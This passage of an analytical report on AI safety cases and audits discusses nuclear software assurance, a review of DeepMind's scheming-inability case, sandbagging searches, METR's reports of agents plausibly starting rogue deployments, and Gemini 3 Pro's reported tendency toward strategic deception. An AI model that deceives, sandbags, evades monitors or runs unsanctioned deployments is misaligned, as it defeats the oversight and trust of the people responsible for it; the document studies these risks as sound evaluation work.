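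Compensating activities do not replace the independent checks, and ONR does not let the same check count as both. Suppose the operator compensates for poor development records with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. The independent checks would then have to be suitably different, though static analysis with another tool could be enough. If these checks reveal many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

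What happens when nobody can get the source code depends on how important the device is to safety. ONR uses three classes, with class 1 the most important:

| Class | Best reliability claim ONR will normally accept | Position on source code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Good practice requires rigorous analysis of the code |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | If all reasonable attempts to get the code fail, statistical testing may be appropriate |
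| 3 | 1 in 100 | The device may be acceptable without the code, given a wide range of other checks |

An operator without the code has to show that it made reasonable efforts to obtain the code and that no practicable alternative exists. Even then, the missing code limits which jobs the device can be used for.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, even if the operator has analysed its code thoroughly. To support that figure by testing, with 99% confidence, the operator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure. If the operator can't show with high confidence that a reactor's computer-based protection system is sound, international reference levels that ONR follows call for an additional, different means of protection. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several weak systems and claim a large total benefit. If three systems each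 fail one time in ten, ONR would normally allow a combined claim of about one in ten, rather than the one in 1,000 that independent failures would give, because their software might all fail for the same reason.

Much of this would work for AI. An evaluator can insist that compensating evidence addresses a named gap and is counted only once. A company that refuses deeper access could still sell its model for low-stakes work, but not for work where a failure would be catastrophic. The warning about combined systems applies to a developer that stacks several filters built on similar language models. A fixed limit on the model's permissions would be a more independent backup than another model monitoring it.

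ONR's testing rules are harder to apply to AI models. A smart device has a narrow job, and its users can't add functions. ONR expects every statistical test to start with the device in the same state, configured as it will be in use, with inputs as varied as real demands and in the same proportions. An AI agent may have a memory, new tools every month and users who are trying to make it misbehave. A relay also can't recognise a test, so 46,000 tests without a failure are much stronger evidence about a relay than about a model that might.

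The production leg would also be difficult. A device manufacturer can follow long-established software standards, but there is no equally settled standard for training a model that is free of hidden aims. Engineers can also learn far more about a device from its source code than anyone can learn about a model from its weights. Much of the gap in evidence would therefore remain even if an AI company handed over the weights, whereas a manufacturer could close most of it by handing over the code.

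Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of one in ten million per year for a catastrophe, which is 1,000 times stricter than the best annual failure rate ONR accepts for a single computer-based system. Nuclear sites reach very low accident rates because a safety system's failure matters only if something else goes wrong at the same time, and other protections remain even then. An AI developer would have to make the same kind of argument, using safeguards that are independent of one another.

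### The review of DeepMind's case

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how many repairs a real case can need. Its main claim was that a model lacking either basic situational awareness or stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind then argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. They relied almost entirely on public documents, though DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers did not see a description of the complete system, a structured analysis of hazards, or details of how staff oversaw the model. They couldn't tell whether "internal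 deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had published it only as research.

They filled some of the gaps themselves. Their model of the system had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and they judged that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, so they chose a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

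The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Many of their suggested repairs match the ones above:

| Defeater | Suggested repair |
|---|---|
| The main claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming in one setting | Narrow the claim, or add arguments about other routes to harm |
| A stealthy model without situational awareness could still cause harm if its prompt supplied the information it needed | Show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one |
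| The case assumes that human oversight works | Provide evidence of how reviewers and monitors perform under realistic attack |
| Commercial pressure may weaken oversight | Limit the claim to a setting with specified oversight, and stop using the case if that oversight is not in place |
| The tests mainly examine the model alone, though tools and surrounding software could make it stealthier | Test the complete system, or limit the claim to what the tests examined |

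DeepMind had also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded by citing a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The CrowdStrike example is good, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also mistakes rather than sabotage, so they count more against DeepMind's broad claim as written than against the narrower claim about scheming that it mostly argued for.

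To weigh the test results, two reviewers asked of each claim whether the results were more to be expected if it was true than if it was false. They graded three steps of the argument separately:

| Step | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
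| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to hide traces of its actions, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. Failure at a third, a long exercise in strategic rule-breaking, could have come from poor planning rather than poor stealth. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

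Most of the situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could fail because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation but chose not to act. The tests also ran mostly in single sessions, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over time through memory. These results could support a narrower version of DeepMind's claim: "Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the forms of stealth and situational awareness measured in our tests." This claim is useful, but it does not show that the model was unable to cause severe harm.

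The reviewers did not estimate overall confidence in the case. They thought an estimate is normally worth making only when an argument is logically sound and its defeaters have been addressed, and DeepMind's case met neither condition. DeepMind had also not said how much confidence the decision required. Omitting the estimate seems right, because a percentage would have suggested that the case only lacked data, when several steps of its argument were missing.

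### DeepMind's side

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published five months before the review, calls this work by DeepMind on misalignment exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers instead applied the standard they would expect of a case that supports a release. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

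The "exploratory" label is only a partial defence, because Google relied on the argument in the same report. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges.

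The reviewers thought the earlier case had left open the possibility of sandbagging, so Google also searched the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts for it, both with automated tools and by hand. It found several in which the model correctly identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the UK AI Security Institute's blue team found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of a model that was sandbagging.

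DeepMind's policy has since moved towards restrictions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the threshold when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. Google will then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model. If the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

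This is close to the change the reviewers wanted, because it no longer depends entirely on the model's inability. But Google considers the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of the company's thresholds, and it relies heavily on capability tests to decide whether a model has reached one. If those tests provide only weak evidence about stealth in real use, Google could add the safeguards too late.

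### Do the decision-makers understand the case?

A revised safety case is of little use if the people approving the release still have the old claim in mind. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose assessing whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. They argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that this is less true when companies are in a hurry and AI can produce a convincing document.

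Their method adds two documents. One, the "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, rests on evidence and fits with outside sources. It also lists the argument's simplifications and assesses whether each is "true enough" for the decision. In the biological weapons example, one such simplification would be treating an "amateur" as someone with no laboratory training.

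In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, the way the organisation has framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. They support this claim by showing that they can explain each one, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For the repaired chat service, an assessor might ask a board member what would happen to the safety claim if a laboratory let its students use a shared account. A board member who had only skimmed the case would probably not know that the claim depends on identity checks.

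Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The robotics example led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests that the exercise can expose gaps as well as document them. It would also add work to an already slow process, since a single round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months. Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding of a safety case but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish understanding from rehearsed answers.

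## What should an auditor report when access was refused, limited or redacted?

Besides the conclusion, readers of an outside audit need to know what the developer refused to show, what the auditor saw but could not publish, and which findings depend on either. Unlike a developer revising its own safety case, they don't know what evidence was left out unless the auditor tells them. AI auditing has no settled rules for reporting this, but financial auditing does, and AI evaluators have begun to develop their own practices.

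### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving each audit of a frontier developer an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
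|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
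| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

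The sample conclusions get stronger with each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor could confirm whether a company had kept to restrictions on dangerous fine-tuning, even if the company had tried to evade them.

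The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. By AAL-3, the remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the paper appeared, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2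 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels quickly show readers that a three-week test and a three-year engagement deserve different amounts of trust. But each level combines time, access and methods, and real audits don't always match a single level on all three. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 lasted 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would. But METR did not test the unreleased models itself, though even an AAL-1 auditor is supposed to test the system under audit. A reader who saw only a level could not tell which item was missing or which finding it affected.

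### How financial auditors report a gap

Financial auditors call an inability to obtain necessary evidence a scope limitation, and many countries' auditors report it under International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705). Failing to get a particular document isn't enough to count. If the auditor can obtain equivalent evidence another way, there is no limitation to report. If not, the wording depends on how much the gap could matter:

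| Possible effect of what the auditor couldn't check | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Not material | Unmodified: the accounts are fair |
| Material but not pervasive | Qualified: the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the gap |
| Material and pervasive | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An effect is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it spreads beyond a few items, covers a substantial part of the accounts, or concerns something readers need in order to understand them. An auditor who couldn't count the stock in one warehouse would probably give a qualified opinion. If a fire had destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

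The rules are stricter if management imposes the limitation after the work has begun. The auditor asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management (usually the board) and looks for other evidence. If the gap could still be material and pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under a related standard, ISA 210, an auditor shouldn't accept an engagement if management's terms would make a disclaimer inevitable, unless the law requires the audit.

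Much of this would carry over to AI. An auditor might be checking three claims about a chat service: that it gives no useful help with weapons, that the company followed its release procedure, and that nobody has found a serious incident in the company's internal use of the model. If the company refuses to provide its internal logs, the auditor can still report on the service and the procedure but has to exclude the claim about incidents. If the company instead refuses to let the auditor check whether the tested model is the one customers get, the gap affects every test result, so a qualified conclusion would be too generous and the auditor should disclaim any conclusion about the service in use.

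Judging whether missing evidence is material is harder in an AI audit than in a financial one. An accountant can compare a missing figure with the company's profits, but there is no comparable scale for a missing set of activations. The AI auditor has to ask what the evidence could plausibly have shown and whether it would have changed the decision at hand. A missing fine-tuning test might therefore be immaterial to a company buying a model to summarise meetings but material to a government worried about biological weapons.

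Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also generally can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because readers might be reassured by the clean part. That seems too strict for AI audits, which usually check several fairly separate claims. But readers of an AI audit could be misled in the same way. If the auditor can't determine whether the tested model is in use, the report shouldn't lead with a favourable finding about the release procedure.

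### When a refusal is evidence

Under ISA 705, a refusal alone leads at most to a disclaimer or a resignation. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong. Courts sometimes go further and presume that the missing evidence would count against whoever withheld it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones, and the shop didn't return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

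An adverse inference treats an unjustified refusal to supply evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out the reasoning in 1981. Suppose every AI company knows its model's risk on a scale from 0 (safest) to 100, the companies are spread evenly along the scale, and each can prove its score for free. If the public assumes that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company below 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies then average 75, so those between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst have a reason to stay silent, and the public can safely assume the worst about any company that does.

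The argument fails when disclosure is costly, because a company with a good score may then stay silent too. It also fails if the public doesn't know that the company has the evidence. A company can't reveal the results of a test it never ran, though an auditor may still want to know why it didn't run one.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how much more often companies with bad results refuse than companies with good ones:

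odds of bad results after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate with bad results ÷ refusal rate with good results)

If a company cites secrecy when it refuses access, an auditor should respond with a narrower request. The company will have fewer innocent reasons to refuse it, so a refusal will be stronger evidence of bad results. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's results are bad. If an outsider asks the company to publish them in full, 90% of companies with bad results would refuse, but so would 70% of those with good results, because competitors could read them. A refusal therefore raises the chance of bad results only to about 24%. If the outsider instead asks the company to show the results to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, 60% of companies with bad results would refuse, compared with 10% of those with good results. A refusal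 would then raise the chance of bad results to 60%.

Several other signs can help distinguish legitimate secrecy from concealment. A company with a legitimate concern can usually name the harm that disclosing each item would cause and offer an alternative, such as a reading room or a check by someone both sides trust. A company that decided what to keep secret before it knew the results deserves more trust than one that decided afterwards. It is a bad sign if a company publishes a measurement when the result is favourable but calls the same measurement confidential when the result is unfavourable.

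Some refusals are hard to interpret even with these signs. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Reports followed two weeks later that the institute would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. By then, Anthropic had declined twice within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Yet the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 later that autumn. A company that grants access to one model and refuses it for another may be hiding something about the second, but it could also be short of time or in a dispute over terms. An evaluator's safest course is to publish a list of the models it asked for and did not receive, so that nobody takes the lack of bad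 news as a pass.

Adverse inference can also discourage testing. If a company knows that outsiders will treat a refusal to share results as evidence against it, it may prefer not to run the tests. An auditor can partly prevent this by treating a missing test as a gap too, at least when a careful developer would have run it.

In most cases, the auditor should report the refusal and leave any adverse inference to the people who decide how to respond, because they can combine it with other information and have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. An auditor who wrote "the model is probably dangerous, because the company refused us access" would be presenting a guess about the company's motives as a finding about the model. ISA 705 takes a sensible middle position. A limitation imposed by management doesn't change the auditor's findings, but it can lead the auditor to reassess the risk of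 fraud and examine everything else more closely.

### Redactions and omissions in METR's early reviews

METR's reviews from October 2025 onwards are probably the best public record of how an AI evaluator handles refused, limited or redacted access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could compare what the public would read with what the company had written. METR also had an unredacted version of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review (METR, 2026) describes both Anthropic's case and the redactions made for the public version.

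A company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking the gap. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey that METR criticised. METR said it had not reviewed whether excluding this evidence was appropriate. A reader who saw no blacked-out text could easily have assumed that nothing important was missing, so a statement about redactions should cover omissions too.

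The same review shows why an auditor should assess whether the company's conclusion is true separately from whether the company has shown that it is. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. If METR had published only its agreement, readers would have thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to support the conclusion.

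METR complained that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such an error can matter in a small sample, and it is hard to spot without seeing the individual answers. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends the first. This is good practice, because otherwise a company that fixes its report after private criticism would appear to have been careful from the start.

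### The pilot that companies could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust.

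The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public information about it could appear in the public one. METR states at the top of the public report that, except where noted, its conclusions did not depend on any important redacted information.

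That statement is helpful, but it has limits, most of which METR sets out itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of details that supported key claims, and METR did not mention those redactions. METR was also fairly slow to challenge redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

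A larger problem is that, until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. METR reports no departures, but under these terms it would not have reported one, so a reader can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused to take part, left halfway through or was never asked. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, those that remain will also look safer than the industry as a whole.

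METR was probably right to accept this for a pilot. Nobody had an established process for the assessment, and four leading companies might not have joined without the option to withdraw. But a future version with the same terms would be hard to rely on, since a company could join and then leave if the results looked bad. METR says later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

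### From one document to 11 weeks of access

Two METR publications from autumn 2026 show how much the basis for a review can vary, even with the same evaluator and company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report using only the internal version of that report. They call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

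| | Frontier Risk Report | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | One internal report | 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews |
| Company's control over publication | Could leave silently or redact its own information, but not block the report | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact any non-public information |
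| Hidden material | None important, except where noted | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the fewest redactions of the three publications but was based on the least evidence. Anthropic had the right to stop its publication but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. That is reassuring about interference, but they saw only one document and couldn't check it against the records behind it. Ranking the three publications by how little the companies redacted would therefore give the wrong idea of which evaluators knew the most.

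For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave more access than METR expected. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It chose not to ask to use the unreleased models itself, so this gap in access was not a refusal.

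Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results:

| Analysis | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
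|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates METR's uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed could move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also judged that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

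The redactions probably matter less for the finding that progress sped up than for the findings about why it did and whether it will continue. Without the hidden evidence, a reader could still conclude from the index that progress had sped up by between 10% and 190%, and METR's overall range is not much narrower. But Brinsa notes that readers cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow further progress. Readers therefore have more reason to trust that progress sped up than that AI was the main cause or that no obvious obstacle lies ahead.

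METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It described some important redactions where they occurred in the text, and listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR states that the text and table together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This tells readers much more than a general warning that some material is missing, because they can see which findings depend on redacted evidence. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, and it says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

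### What the public version of a report left out

A companion review shows the difference that access to an unredacted document can make. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

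METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published statement wasn't false, but a reader would probably have pictured a number further below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

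This kind of gap is hard to find from outside because no blacked-out passage marks where the doubt was removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors at the highest levels systematically compare a company's public documents with its private ones, as one safeguard against selective disclosure. The comparison seems easy enough to use at much lower levels too. An auditor who has both versions could report every place where the private text is less confident than the public one, without revealing the underlying figures.

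### Embedded evaluators

Before the October review appeared, Anthropic had begun embedding METR staff and giving them access similar to its own employees'. The reviewers had taken on their work before the company announced this arrangement, and they expect different terms in future. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

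Embedding an evaluator in a company solves much of the problem of access but makes the problem of publication worse. An evaluator who reads a company's internal documents every day will learn much that they can't repeat, so their reports will increasingly rest on evidence that readers can't see. They may also come to depend on the company even if they own no shares in it. METR relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it still admitted that wanting to keep good relationships with companies had influenced its earlier pilot.

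A company can also choose which evaluators to let in. Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK institute while METR was working inside the company. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to be favourable. They also want financial relationships published and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Giving several evaluators the same access would also help, if they reach their conclusions separately and any of them can publish a disagreement.

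### Parliament's request for the unredacted report

During the dispute over METR's November assessment, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. His letter gave the company a week to hand it over or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

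Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White gave this one reason for all the redactions without addressing each one. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

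Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence.

Byrne's second letter makes a narrower request, so a refusal would be more informative. Competitors would not see a confidential copy unless someone leaked it, which weakens the company's stated reason for refusing. That reason still has some force, because a parliamentary committee isn't a security agency, a single leak would be irreversible, and the information might be valuable enough to justify unusual caution. If Anthropic refuses again, letting an expert whom the committee trusts read the report on the company's premises would address most of these concerns, and refusing that arrangement would be much harder to excuse.

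The redactions are weak grounds for suspecting that METR's main finding is false. An adverse inference usually means suspecting that a company is hiding evidence against a favourable conclusion, but here the conclusion is worrying and the company says it broadly agrees. METR has also seen the evidence and listed what it could not discuss. The redactions might conceal evidence that the situation is worse than "about twice as fast" suggests, or merely details that a competitor could copy, and an outsider can't tell which.

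Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in general, the public should get a summary or a redacted version of the report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive every unredacted report and could also inspect the audit. Whether a legislature or regulator can require this depends on its legal powers, which the next section covers.

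### Publishing evidence or publishing verdicts

Outsiders might not need the evidence if they had good reason to trust the evaluator's judgement, just as readers of a company's accounts rarely see the auditor's working papers. Cotra argues that AI is not ready for this, because companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Even an honest and expert evaluator is therefore making a personal judgement, and other people can't learn from it or correct it unless they can see what it was based on. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards by relying on judgements whose basis is hidden.

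Readers can rely on a financial auditor's short opinion because detailed standards govern how the auditor reached it and, in many countries, an inspector can check the work. Neither safeguard exists yet for judgements about whether an AI system might escape human control. Readers could rely more on a verdict alone if both existed, so the case for publishing the evidence is strongest while the methods are unsettled.

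The November assessment was only partly published, but outsiders could still use it to draw their own conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

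The best argument for redaction is that some evidence about risk is dangerous to publish. If the redacted details would help other developers move faster, publishing them would add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions partly on these grounds, while conceding that they made METR's work harder to check. Keeping such details secret also helps a company compete, and outsiders cannot tell that motive from concern about safety.

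The risk of helping competitors is a much stronger reason to redact methods than measurements. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from a statement that progress has doubled, or from the number of experiments behind that claim. The evaluator could publish the measurements, the range of interpretations it considered and any disagreement within its team, while leaving out how the company achieved the results. On this view, a company should have to justify each redaction by the harm it prevents, not just claim that the whole subject is sensitive.

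### A record of access

Auditors could make most of this routine by attaching a short record of access to every report. For the invented chat service, part of it might read:

| Evidence | What happened | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with its filters | Received for three weeks | None |
| Permission to fine-tune the model | Requested on 2 June; refused on security grounds; the company also declined to run the test itself under our supervision | We can't say whether the model has abilities it did not show |
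| Logs of internal use | Read on site; we may not quote them | We found no serious incident, but readers can't check this |
| Private version of the company's risk report | Received; less confident than the public version about the filters | We relied on the private version |
| Training records | Not requested | We reach no conclusion about how the model was trained |

A reader deciding whether to draw an adverse inference would need the details in the second row: what the auditor asked for, why the request was refused, and whether the company turned down a less intrusive alternative. Without the last row, readers may blame the company for a gap that the auditor chose to leave.

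An auditor can publish such a record only if the contract allows it. METR could describe Anthropic's redactions in November because it had secured that right beforehand. In the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text, including any complaint about access. The right to disclose refusals and redactions is therefore worth settling before work begins, while the company still wants the auditor to take the job. An auditor who can't get that right should consider turning the job down, as a financial auditor would if the terms made a disclaimer of opinion inevitable.

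The contract should also cover what happens if the company withdraws. Banning unannounced withdrawals might keep some companies away, at least while audits remain voluntary. One compromise is to let a company leave quietly during a short opening period, before the auditor has any results, and to announce any later withdrawal and its date. The contract could also set dates when redactions expire. Details of a training method that are valuable to competitors now may be common knowledge a year later, and the auditor could then publish them without another negotiation.

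## What do laws and codes require when the evidence is incomplete?

An auditor working under a contract gets only the access that the company agrees to, but the law can require more. In the European Union, a regulator can now demand a model's weights. A developer that follows the EU's official code of practice has to allow for extra uncertainty if it could not find a qualified outsider to test its model. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they did. The US government has a framework for evaluating frontier models but has kept nearly all of it secret.

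### The EU's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the relevant part of the Code.

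Companies that sign "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions.

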